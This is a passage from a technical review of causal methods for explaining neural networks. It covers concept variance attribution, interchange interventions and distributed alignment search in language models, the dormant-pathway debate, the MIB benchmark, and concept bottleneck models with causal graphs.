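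The simulation also suits ICON's rule of assigning shared variance to the stronger concept. The concepts that affect the image are independent, so when two concepts are correlated, at most one of them affects the image, and the rule is usually right. In real data, correlated concepts such as age and blood pressure may both influence a network, and the simulation does not measure how well ICON handles that case.

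Rane and colleagues also trained skin cancer classifiers on images in which up to 90% of melanoma cases had an added microscope lens. ICON's score for the lens at the output, measured as a share of explained variance, rose from about 0 to 43% as the networks relied more on the lens. They then audited a network trained without the lens, using images in which the lens and melanoma were strongly correlated. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's reached 12%.

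In a study of brain scans, ICON identified sex as the main concept behind a network's predictions of binge drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The retraining supports ICON's result because it changes what the network can learn instead of reanalysing the same records.

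A network that predicts age from brain scans was harder to assess. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts, leaving 22% unexplained. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a separate test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction after controlling for age and other concepts. However, ICON's rule weighs age against the other concepts when attributing variance, so the 77% could include the effect of a shortcut that closely follows age.

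ICON does not solve the duck puzzle either. If visible feet are the only listed concept and the layer responds only to water, ICON assigns 36% of the variance to feet and leaves 64% unexplained. The large remainder is a useful warning, but it does not identify water as the missing concept, and it could also come from a listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly, which ICON cannot fully detect. Rane and colleagues leave open when these shares of variance have a causal meaning, and recommend following up with targeted tests. Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, take a causal approach, extending variance-based measures to counterfactual outcomes by analogy with heritability in twin studies.

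### What labels and predictions can identify

If an auditor has only the feet labels and the predictions, the effect of visible feet is not identifiable. Photographs with visible feet and the answer "duck" make up 10% of the total. These answers would stay the same if the feet were visible in every photograph, but the auditor cannot tell what the network would answer for the half in which the feet are now hidden. The share of "duck" answers could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Likewise, it could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if the feet were hidden in every photograph. Hiding the feet could thus change the share by anything from a 20-point decrease to an 80-point increase. The true effect is zero, but more photographs would not narrow this range.

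Labelling more concepts can help. In the simulation, labelling circles allowed FCI to rule out an effect of triangles without identifying the hidden cause. This requires faithfulness and a suitable concept among the labels. Without such a concept, FCI may return only possible causes, and Sani and colleagues accept that the data then support only weak conclusions unless the auditor knows more about the causal structure. A definite arrow establishes that an effect exists, but estimating its size requires further assumptions because a hidden common cause may account for part of the association.

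Some comparisons are impossible because the data lacks the necessary examples. Rane and colleagues wanted to test the age predictor on people whose employment status was unrelated to their age, but the youngest groups contained no retired people. They could not construct the sample, so they could not check the probe's highest-ranked concept this way.

Validating a causal graph is difficult for the same reason, since no list of correct arrows exists to compare it with. Schkoda, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, propose a partial check that uses only observational data. It withholds the joint observations of two variables, predicts one from the other with the help of the causal model, and tests the prediction. A failure is evidence against the discovery algorithm, but a success does not prove that the graph is correct. Sani and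 colleagues suggest a more direct test, which would require editing the inputs to generate realistic X-rays with and without effusion and see whether the prediction changes.

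## Concepts as internal variables of a trained network

An auditor who has a network's weights can overwrite its activations during a run to test whether the network computes a concept from the input and uses it to produce the output. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. Activations aren't labeled with concepts, so the researcher has to propose a concept, find where the network represents it, and show that changing the activations there changes the output in the way that changing the concept would.

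### Moving a carry between two sums

People add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 if the result is ten or more, and then adding the tens digits and the carry. This procedure is a small causal model in which the ones digits cause the carry, and the carry and the tens digits cause the first digit of the answer. To find out whether a network adds in this way, Geiger and colleagues align this high-level model with the network. An alignment assigns each variable in the model its own part of the network, such as a group of neurons, and leaves the other parts unassigned.

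An interchange intervention tests the alignment with two inputs, called the base and the source. Let the base be 14 + 11 and the source 17 + 15. The correct answers are 25 and 32, and only the source has a carry. If the base receives the source's carry in the high-level model, its tens digits and the carry add up to 3, its ones digit is still 5, and the answer is 35. The researcher then does the same in the network:

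1. Run the network on 17 + 15 and record the activations aligned with the carry.
2. Run it on 14 + 11, but overwrite those activations with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers finish and compare the answer with 35.

If the network returns 25, the swap had no effect, and if it returns 32, the swap moved the whole answer. An answer of 35 supports the alignment but is not conclusive, because the source's answer also begins with a 3, and activations that store the first digit of the answer would produce 35 as well. Using 47 + 25 as the source separates the two explanations. Its answer is 72, so moving the carry still gives 35, but moving the first digit gives 75. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with a base of 17 + 25 and a source of 30 + 47, and warns that careless sampling of sources can leave out the cases that matter.

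Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network N and the high-level model H give the same output. For a set 𝒟 of pairs of a base b and a source s,

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal D}\mathbf 1\big[N_{b\leftarrow s}=H_{b\leftarrow s}\big]$$

If every base is its own source, the score only measures how often the two models produce the same output on ordinary inputs. A score of 100% means the high-level model predicts the network's output under every tested intervention. This is the exact transformation described in an earlier section, restricted to those interventions.

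The alignment determines how activations translate into carry values. Geiger and colleagues give each activation the value the carry has in the high-level model for the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but only one has a carry, no consistent translation exists and the alignment fails.

They check the method on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network receives two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has one intermediate variable per pair, which records whether the two shapes are equal. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and a separate source for each variable. The network and the model give the same output in every case.

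### Distributed alignment search

In trained networks, though, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts. Suppose s is the sum of the tens digits and c is the carry. One neuron holds s + 2c, another holds s − 2c, and the later layers compute the first digit of the answer as three quarters of the first neuron plus a quarter of the second. Both neurons equal 2 for the base input 14 + 11, while for the source input 47 + 25 the first equals 8 and the second equals 4.

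| Copied from the source | Neurons after the swap | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 8 and 2 | 6.5 |
| Second neuron | 2 and 4 | 2.5 |
| Both neurons | 8 and 4 | 7 |
| The difference between them | 4 and 0 | 3 |

Only the last swap gives the 3 that a carry should produce. The difference between the neurons is 4c and their sum is 2s, so copying the difference while keeping the sum transfers only the carry.

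Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, finds such combinations by training:

1. Choose a layer and a token position. The activation there is a list h of n numbers.
2. Rotate it. An n × n orthogonal matrix, random at first, expresses h in new coordinates without losing information.
3. Assign k of the new coordinates to the carry. Their directions span a subspace of the layer.
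4. Run the base and the source, give the base the source's k coordinates, keep its other n − k, rotate back and finish the run.
5. Score the output. The loss is small if the network gives a high probability to the answer that the high-level model returns after the same swap.
6. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights, and repeat with other pairs. Then measure the IIA on new pairs.

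If the rows of a matrix A are the k chosen directions, the fourth step replaces the base's activation with

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+A^{\top}A\,(h_s-h_b)$$

In the example with two neurons, A has the single row (1, −1)/√2. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the task with pairs of shapes. Its weights did not show how it solved the task, but DAS found a rotation under which the high-level model fitted the network.

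A probe may find information that the network never uses, while DAS searches for directions that change the output. But a search that rewards any successful change may also find directions that affect the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem using a network that copies a number. For an input x, the network's three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

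Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and the researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit. The first unit carries the information about the source and the second affects the output, but swapping either one alone does not change the output. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

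Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The test sentence names Mary and John, then names John again as giving a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but had found no significant contribution from the eighth MLP layer, one of the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. They still used DAS to search that layer for a direction that carries the name's position, and did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

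| Swapped part | Eighth MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the component that later parts read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the component that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing a component that has no influence of its own eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. Everything the model computes at the last word goes through the residual stream, which leaves less room for an alternative path. In the residual stream column, "read" refers only to the three attention heads that mainly choose the name, so the component they don't read can still have a small effect through other heads.

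In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test would also reject good directions. In the copying network, Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the faithful direction. But this direction also has a component that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues swap using only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

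This result depends on the length of the remainder. If the swap overwrites everything along the remainder's direction, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. But the suspicious direction also passes, because a single output depends on only one direction. Without the rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, better than the faithful direction's 1.8. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the dormant pathway in the copying network. The MLP layer in GPT-2 is a fairer case because it has 768 outputs.

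Wu and colleagues also argue that nothing stops a network's inputs from varying its activations in directions that later layers ignore, so what Makelov and colleagues call an illusion is an ordinary fact about geometry. They describe the copying network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating this network's hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions, but they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of the MLP layer with the residual stream.

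Researchers also dispute the strength of the GPT-2 evidence. The direction in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own study of another language model reached an accuracy of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the prediction.

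Both sides accept that the swap changes the output, but they disagree about whether it reveals a variable that the network uses. The result for the whole layer is more informative here than the 4.2%. If the layer normally passed the position of the repeated name to the rest of the network, replacing all of it should have weakened the correct answer. Two parts of the layer could carry the position and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this happens in every such layer. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the search finds only what the network learned.

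### States that no input produces

The state (3, 2, 1) can't occur in an ordinary run of the copying network, because the network's second unit is always 0. Interchange interventions are supposed to avoid such states. Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that these interventions, unlike those that add noise or insert a constant, only set a component to values it would really take.

That is true of the swapped part on its own, but its combination with the unswapped part may be new. Even the faithful swap, which replaces only the third unit, gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces because real inputs always give the first and third units the same value. This is harmless because the output ignores the first unit. In (3, 2, 1), however, the unit with the unnatural value does affect the output. It therefore helps to check whether later layers use the unnatural values, as well as whether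 the state as a whole is unusual.

An intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, so some unnatural combinations are intended. The ones digits 4 and 1 never produce a carry, so giving the base 14 + 11 the source's carry creates a combination that no real sum has. If the network also keeps the ones digits and compares them with the carry in a later layer, the contradiction may make it behave in a way it never would on a real sum. In that case, an answer other than 35 would not prove that the network has no internal variable for the carry.

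Activation steering departs further from ordinary runs. It adds a fixed list of numbers to an activation to push the output towards, say, a more positive tone. Geiger and colleagues note that steering may act on a part of the network that has the same value for every input. An interchange intervention on that part would do nothing, since its value is the same for the base and the source. Successful steering therefore shows how to control a network, which may be all the user needs, but it may not show how the network reaches its usual answers.

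### Patching, ablation and attribution as tests of one kind

Interchange interventions are also called activation patching. Geiger and colleagues show that several other techniques also test a high-level model, and that they differ in which model they test.

| Technique | High-level model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Concept effects, as in CEBaB | Concept → output | How does the output respond to the concept? |
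| Mediation analysis | Input → part → output | Does the whole effect of the input pass through this part? |
| Ablation | Input → output ← on/off switch | Does the behaviour depend on this part? |
| Activation patching | Any model with intermediate variables | Does this part play the role of the variable? |

Ablation disables a part of the network, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. It can reveal whether a network uses a concept, but not how. In a network that adds by carrying, setting the carry to zero would change the answer to 17 + 15 from 32 to 22 and leave the answer to 14 + 11 at 25. This would show that some sums depend on the carry, but not that setting the carry to one would change the answer to 14 + 11 to 35.

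The framework also covers integrated gradients, a method of feature attribution. The method moves gradually from a baseline y′ to the actual values y and adds up each variable's contribution to the change in the output f:

$$\text{IG}_i(y,y')=(y_i-y_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\delta y+(1-\delta)y'\big)}{\partial y_i}\,d\delta$$

The scores sum to f(y) − f(y′). Users often choose zero as the baseline and apply the method to raw inputs. Geiger and colleagues apply it to hidden activations and take the baseline from a source input. The sum of the scores is then the effect of an interchange intervention with the sign reversed. For 14 + 11, suppose a hidden unit is 0 for this input and 1 for the source, and adds ten times its value to the answer. Its score is (0 − 1) × 10 = −10, and the answer after the swap is 25 − (−10) = 35. The attribution and the intervention thus measure the same effect,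 although computing the integral is a slow way to obtain it.

Attribution to raw inputs cannot show whether a network uses a carry. With a baseline of zero, the scores for 17 + 15 are 17 for the first number and 15 for the second, because the inputs do not interact in a sum. Every network that adds correctly gets these scores. Scores for hidden features can distinguish these networks because they depend on how each network computes its answer.

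They also depend on how the researcher divides the hidden layer. In the earlier example with two neurons, giving 14 + 11 a carry changes the neurons from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0, and the first digit of the answer from 2 to 3. If the researcher scores each neuron separately, the first contributes 1.5 to the change in the digit and the second contributes −0.5. If the features are instead the sum of the neurons and their difference, the difference contributes 1 and the sum contributes nothing. A researcher has to find hidden features before scoring them, whereas pixels and tokens come with the data.

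### The MIB benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares ways of finding them. Part of it, the causal-variable track, supplies high-level models and pairs of inputs, and scores how well each method locates a given variable. It has five tasks:

- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box;
- ARC (Easy), multiple-choice science questions at school level;
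- addition of two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carry;
- RAVEL, questions about a city's country, continent and language;
- the task with Mary and John.

The two multiple-choice tasks have the same two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter of the answer. Suppose the base input's options are labeled A, B, C and D, the source input's are labeled W, X, Y and Z, and the source's last option is correct. Replacing the base's position variable with the source's should make the network answer D, while replacing the letter variable should make it answer Z.

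The simplest method swaps the whole activation. Three others use the high-level model's answers to learn a mask, which selects the features to swap. The features can be individual neurons, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Only DAS learns the features themselves from the high-level model. The scores below are IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

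| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Multiple choice, letter | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| ARC, position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| ARC, letter | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
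| RAVEL, continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

DAS did best on average in every row, as expected given its extra supervision. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoders and principal components were generally no better than plain neurons, even though researchers use both to find more meaningful units. DAS also had the lowest errors on the task with Mary and John, which is scored by the squared error of the predicted preference for the correct name. Its errors were 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for the name itself, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole attention heads.

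Swapping the whole activation can transfer the answer's letter perfectly in some layers, because near the end of the computation the activation contains little else that matters. It works less well for the answer's position, which shares its layers with other variables. In half of RAVEL's tests, the answer should stay the same. For example, if the prompt asks for a city's language, swapping the city's continent should have no effect.

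The carry was the hardest variable. A swap that does nothing would score about 25%, since half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the base and the source have the same carry. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured 26% for a randomly chosen subspace. Compared with these baselines, 54% for Llama is modest, and DAS reached only 31% on Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma's splits it into digits. They conclude that these networks may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Published versions of the benchmark report different carry scores, and the scores given here are those that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce.

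The benchmark leaves out every pair in which the network answers either original question incorrectly. Its scores therefore cover only sums the networks get right, and the networks might represent the carry differently in sums they get wrong.

### Learning the intervention from the possible answers

To train DAS, a researcher has to write down the high-level model before studying the network. Muratore and Mathis point out that the accuracy score uses only the answer that model gives after each swap, not its steps. They propose that the researcher instead specify only a "semantic program", which consists of a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

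For the position of the correct option, the list contains the question's own labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take over the source's position. The network supplies the rest. If o₁ to o_k are the listed answers and p is the probability the network gives to each, its reading of an input x is

$$q_i(x)=\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j\mid x)}$$

A network that gives 0.70 to the second label and 0.05 to each of the others has a reading of about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the rest. The subspace is trained so that the swap gives the base the source's reading over the base's own labels. Training uses no correct answers, and the researcher can pair the inputs at random. Muratore and Mathis allow only linear maps, because a successful alignment shows less when the map is nonlinear.

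On Llama, the method scored 80% for the position in ARC, and DAS scored 74%. For the carry, the method scored 52% and DAS 54%. On RAVEL, the method did worse than DAS. The published DAS baselines had less training data and fewer updates, and when Muratore and Mathis matched both, the two methods performed equally well. In one layer of Gemma, the variety of the sources mattered far more than how they were paired with bases. Shuffling the pairs changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points, but drawing the sources from a smaller set of prompts lowered the accuracy by 5.6 points.

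Training a subspace on the network's own answers also helps when those answers are wrong. Gemma answered about 80% of 2,241 science questions correctly. In tests where it had answered the source question incorrectly, a swap passed on its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. This favours using the network's own answers, because an internal variable should reflect what the network computes.

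Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that writes a requested value into the subspace without using a source input. For the position variable in multiple-choice questions, it produced the requested answer in 94.8% of tests. The same controller succeeded in 81.7% of tests with a DAS subspace and 83.9% with principal components, although DAS had been far better than principal components at locating the variable. For the carry, it succeeded in 63.7% of tests, where chance is 50%. Locating a variable therefore does not guarantee being able to control it.

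For some variables, this saves the researcher little work. The list for the carry consists of the two possible sums, with and without a carry, so the researcher must solve each problem to write it. Muratore and Mathis also acknowledge that a successful subspace may not be the only one, and that it may work through a dormant pathway.

### How many interventions are enough

An accuracy score comes from a limited number of swaps, and researchers often look at the results before deciding whether to run more. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. The true score is then an average over that population, and the experiment estimates it. If every result lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the estimate is within

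$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true score with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 tests. At one site in Muratore and Mathis's experiments, a single test pair was worth 0.8 points, which implies about 125 pairs and a margin of 12 points. The formula is conservative, but even a narrower interval would not separate methods that differ by a point or two.

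The formula is not valid if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to the observed variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than one based on the formula above.

In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and measured how often the original and reduced networks agreed after swaps between two images. Each remaining neuron had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

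| Neurons kept | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| A merged set, with learned replacements for the rest | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| A random half | 0.954 | 0.521 |

When 10% of the neurons were swapped, 64 tests were enough to certify that the first network's agreement was at least 0.90. When 50% were swapped, no reduced network came close to that level. Part of the drop may occur because mixing half of one image's activations with half of another's creates a state unlike that produced by any real digit. A faithfulness score means little without a description of the swaps used to compute it.

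Asiaee also tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. In a run on an altered prompt, restoring 13 heads to their normal activations recovered about 97% of the model's preference for the correct name, and restoring only three recovered about 96%. For the 13 heads, 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%.

These guarantees concern the size of an effect, not its interpretation. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from establishing that the proposed variable captures the network's causal structure. A swap that reliably changes the output through a dormant pathway would also pass, and more tests would only make its score more precise.

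## Models built with a layer of concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for a concept, a builder can reserve a place for it before training. Pang Wei Koh and co-workers proposed this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part, h, computes the output from that list alone:

$$x\;\to\;\hat c=g(x)\;\to\;\hat y=h(\hat c)$$

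A bird classifier of this kind might predict 0.9 for "yellow belly" and 0.1 for "hooked bill", then use h to predict the species from those numbers. A user who sees that the bill is hooked can change the 0.1 to 1 and run h again. This intervention is well defined because the concept has one slot and h returns one output for every list of numbers, so the user doesn't have to specify what the hooked bill looks like. It may still differ from what "make the bill hooked" suggests, because the slot may carry other information and because changing one concept may require changing others.

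### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's slot carries information beyond the concept. Suppose a bottleneck has to tell three species apart with a single concept, "yellow belly". Species A and B have yellow bellies and species C does not, so a yes or no could not separate A from B. But the slot holds a probability, and training may produce values of 0.99 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.05 for C. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%, and h can still identify all three species. If a user correctly enters 1 to confirm that a bird of species B has a yellow belly, the network wrongly changes its prediction from B to A.

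Rounding every slot to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but then the network could no longer separate A from B. Builders with an incomplete list of concepts therefore have to choose between accuracy and slots that match their labels.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) measures something close to leakage in an ordinary bottleneck trained on photographs of 200 bird species. The network has 112 concepts, about seven of which are present in a typical photograph. For each photograph, the researchers set one concept at a time to absent and recorded how much the output changed. Concepts that the labels already listed as absent accounted for 58.4% of the total change, although the network predicted 97.7% of the concepts correctly.

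Not all of this is leakage. An accuracy of 97.7% means between two and three mistakes per photograph, and a concept wrongly predicted as present will affect the output. If all concepts had equal weight, such mistakes could explain a share of at most 27%. Small leftovers in the roughly 105 other slots also add up. With equal weights, an average leftover of 0.09 would produce the whole 58.4%. A leftover that is the same in every photograph carries no information, so the figure measures how much the output depends on supposedly empty slots, but not what they contain.

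### A bottleneck that restrains absent concepts

Rountree and colleagues designed the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) to reduce this dependence. It builds on an existing network, which stays frozen, and works in three steps:

1. The frozen network turns the input into a list of activations.
2. An encoder turns the activations into one vector per concept. Training pushes the vector's length towards 1 if the concept is present and towards 0 if it is absent. The direction is free to record details, such as how steep a climb is.
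3. An attention layer weighs the vectors and computes the output from them alone. It has no constant terms, so a vector of length zero adds nothing.

Setting a concept's vector to zero isn't the same as deleting the concept, because the empty slot keeps some attention weight, which changes the weights of the other concepts by a common factor.

Besides errors in the output and the concepts, training also penalises three departures from the intended behaviour. The "necessity" penalty applies if the output changes when a typical "present" vector replaces the vector of an absent concept. A separate model that has learned the distribution of each concept's vectors supplies the replacement. The "sufficiency" penalty applies if the contributions of the present concepts, each switched on alone, don't add up to the correct output. The "independence" penalty applies if the contributions of all concepts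 don't add up to their joint effect. An optional fourth term stops a few of the present concepts from producing the whole output.

The necessity penalty conflicts with the original purpose of a bottleneck. A user who switches on an absent concept usually wants the output to change, but the penalty trains the network to keep it the same. Rountree and colleagues evaluate where the network's effects come from, but not how well it responds to users' corrections.

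The main test uses a simulated aircraft that must control its pitch and roll to stay behind another aircraft. The four concepts are "lead pursuit" (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), "lag pursuit" (it points behind), "climb" and "dive". One from each pair is always present.

To measure effects, the researchers borrow the interventional indirect effect from mediation analysis, a set of methods that epidemiologists use to divide a treatment's effect among the variables it passes through. They take one set of test cases with lead pursuit and climb, for example, and another with lag pursuit and climb. For a given flight situation, they pick a similar case from each set, A and B, and replace the concept vectors of the first with those of the second, one group at a time. The two pursuit slots form one group and every other slot is a group of its own. The effect of group G is the average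 change in the output when its vectors switch:

$$\text{IE}_G=\mathbb E\big[h(M_G^{B},M_{\text{rest}})-h(M_G^{A},M_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

M_rest stands for the other vectors, some already replaced and some not. The average covers every order of replacement, so the effect is a Shapley value with groups of slots as players. The table gives the share of the effects that passes through present and absent concepts, averaged over ten training runs. CW-Net is an earlier design that stores each concept as a single number.

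| Network | Present concepts | Absent concepts | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.125 |
| CCW-Net without the extra penalties | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.124 |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.122 |

Two of the four concepts are always present, so an even spread would give 50%. Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The penalties add about six percentage points, and the 95% intervals with and without them overlap slightly.

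These percentages divide up only the information that the slots hold beyond whether a concept is present or absent. The share for the climb slot, for example, comes from switching between lead and lag pursuit. The aircraft is climbing in both cases, so a slot that held only "present" or "absent" would not affect the output. In the slot of an absent concept, the additional information is leakage. In the slot of a present concept, it may be a legitimate detail, such as the steepness of the climb, or information about the pursuit stored under the wrong label. The measure counts both as a success.

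The network relies heavily on this additional information, since four yes-or-no concepts cannot specify an exact pitch and roll. In a version with a larger encoder, replacing the vectors with single numbers raised the control error from 0.123 to 0.412. In a driving simulator, replacing one number per concept with vectors of 16 numbers lowered the control error from 0.0419 to 0.0031, but also lowered the share of the effect that passed through the present concept from 89.8% to 71.9%.

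Another test added a placebo concept, which has no role in flying the aircraft. Without the extra penalties, the placebo's slot carried 98.2% of the effect. The penalties lowered this to 28.2%. The control error and the accuracy of the real concepts were almost the same in both cases, so a user would not have noticed the problem from either measure. Label errors cause a similar problem. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the concept labels, the present concepts' share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the version with the larger encoder, while the concept accuracy hardly changed.

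### Smoking and cholesterol

CCW-Net and ordinary bottlenecks are flat, meaning every concept feeds directly into the output and none feeds into another. This leaves out effects of one concept on another, such as those in a toy graph from *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) that explains predictions of cardiac arrest. In that graph, smoking influences cholesterol and weight as well as the prediction.

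Suppose 75% of smokers and 25% of non-smokers have high cholesterol, and a network adds 0.3 to a patient's risk score for smoking and 0.4 for high cholesterol. If a user changes "non-smoker" to "smoker", a flat bottleneck adds 0.3 to the score and leaves cholesterol unchanged, which gives the direct effect of smoking. A model that includes the arrow from smoking to cholesterol also raises the probability of high cholesterol from 25% to 75%, so the expected score rises by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the total effect.

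The right update depends on why the user overwrites the concept. A user who wants to know what would happen if the patient took up smoking needs the total effect. A doctor who corrects a mistake is adding an observation rather than intervening. If the patient's record already contains a blood test showing low cholesterol, learning that the patient smokes should hardly change that value. A correction can also be evidence about the concept's causes. For example, learning that a patient has high cholesterol makes it more likely that the patient smokes. Most designs with a graph nevertheless treat corrections as interventions and update only the concepts downstream of the corrected one.

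### A surrogate with a graph

DiConStruct doesn't replace the model it explains. It is a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the scores of a black box together with the concept labels. Moreira and colleagues take the graph as given, either from experts or from an algorithm that searches for causal structure in data. For each input, a network estimates a starting probability uₖ for every concept, and the graph adds the influence of the concept's direct causes:

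$$\hat c_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sigma^{-1}(u_k)+\sum_{j\to k}w_{jk}\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat c_j)\Big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and b and w are learned constants. In the "local" version, the weights w vary with the input.

A change in smoking could affect cholesterol through these equations. But when Moreira and colleagues calculate attributions, they change one concept and keep the predictions for all the others fixed. Their "total concept effect" is therefore a direct effect, which would be 0.3 for smoking in the example above.

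They tested the method on a classifier that recognises warblers and on a private dataset of online payments, some of them fraudulent. Fidelity is 1 minus the average difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's.

| Surrogate | Warblers | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Flat bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, local, best graph | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| DiConStruct, local, no arrows between concepts | 98.6% | 99.4% |

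The last row shows that the graph did not produce the gain. The local version receives the black box's score as an input, which makes the score easier to reproduce. High fidelity also does not determine the attributions. Two surrogates for the same fraud model, both without arrows between concepts, passed the same thresholds for fidelity and concept accuracy, but one concept's attribution was nearly constant across payments in one surrogate and varied widely in the other. Moreira and colleagues did not test whether the surrogate and the black box respond similarly to a change in a concept, which is what the attributions are meant to show.

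### Graphs inside the predictor

Other designs put the graph into the model that makes the predictions. Gabriele Dominici and co-workers developed causal concept embedding models, now called causal concept graph models, which represent each concept by a vector and arrange the concepts and the output in a graph. The graph may be known in advance or learned, and a change to one concept passes along the graph's arrows to later ones. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, describe a learned graph of this kind as a causal structure, whereas De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that it captures only associations.

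De Felice and colleagues try to build a causal graph by combining data with written knowledge. An algorithm first searches the data for dependencies and leaves an arrow's direction open if the data do not determine it. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction or deletes the connection. It answers ten times, and the method uses the most frequent answer. They tested the method on 10,000 samples from each of five networks whose true arrows are known, and counted the mistakes.

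| Network (number of true arrows) | Flat bottleneck | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, medical diagnosis (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs, protein signalling (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder, weather (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 |

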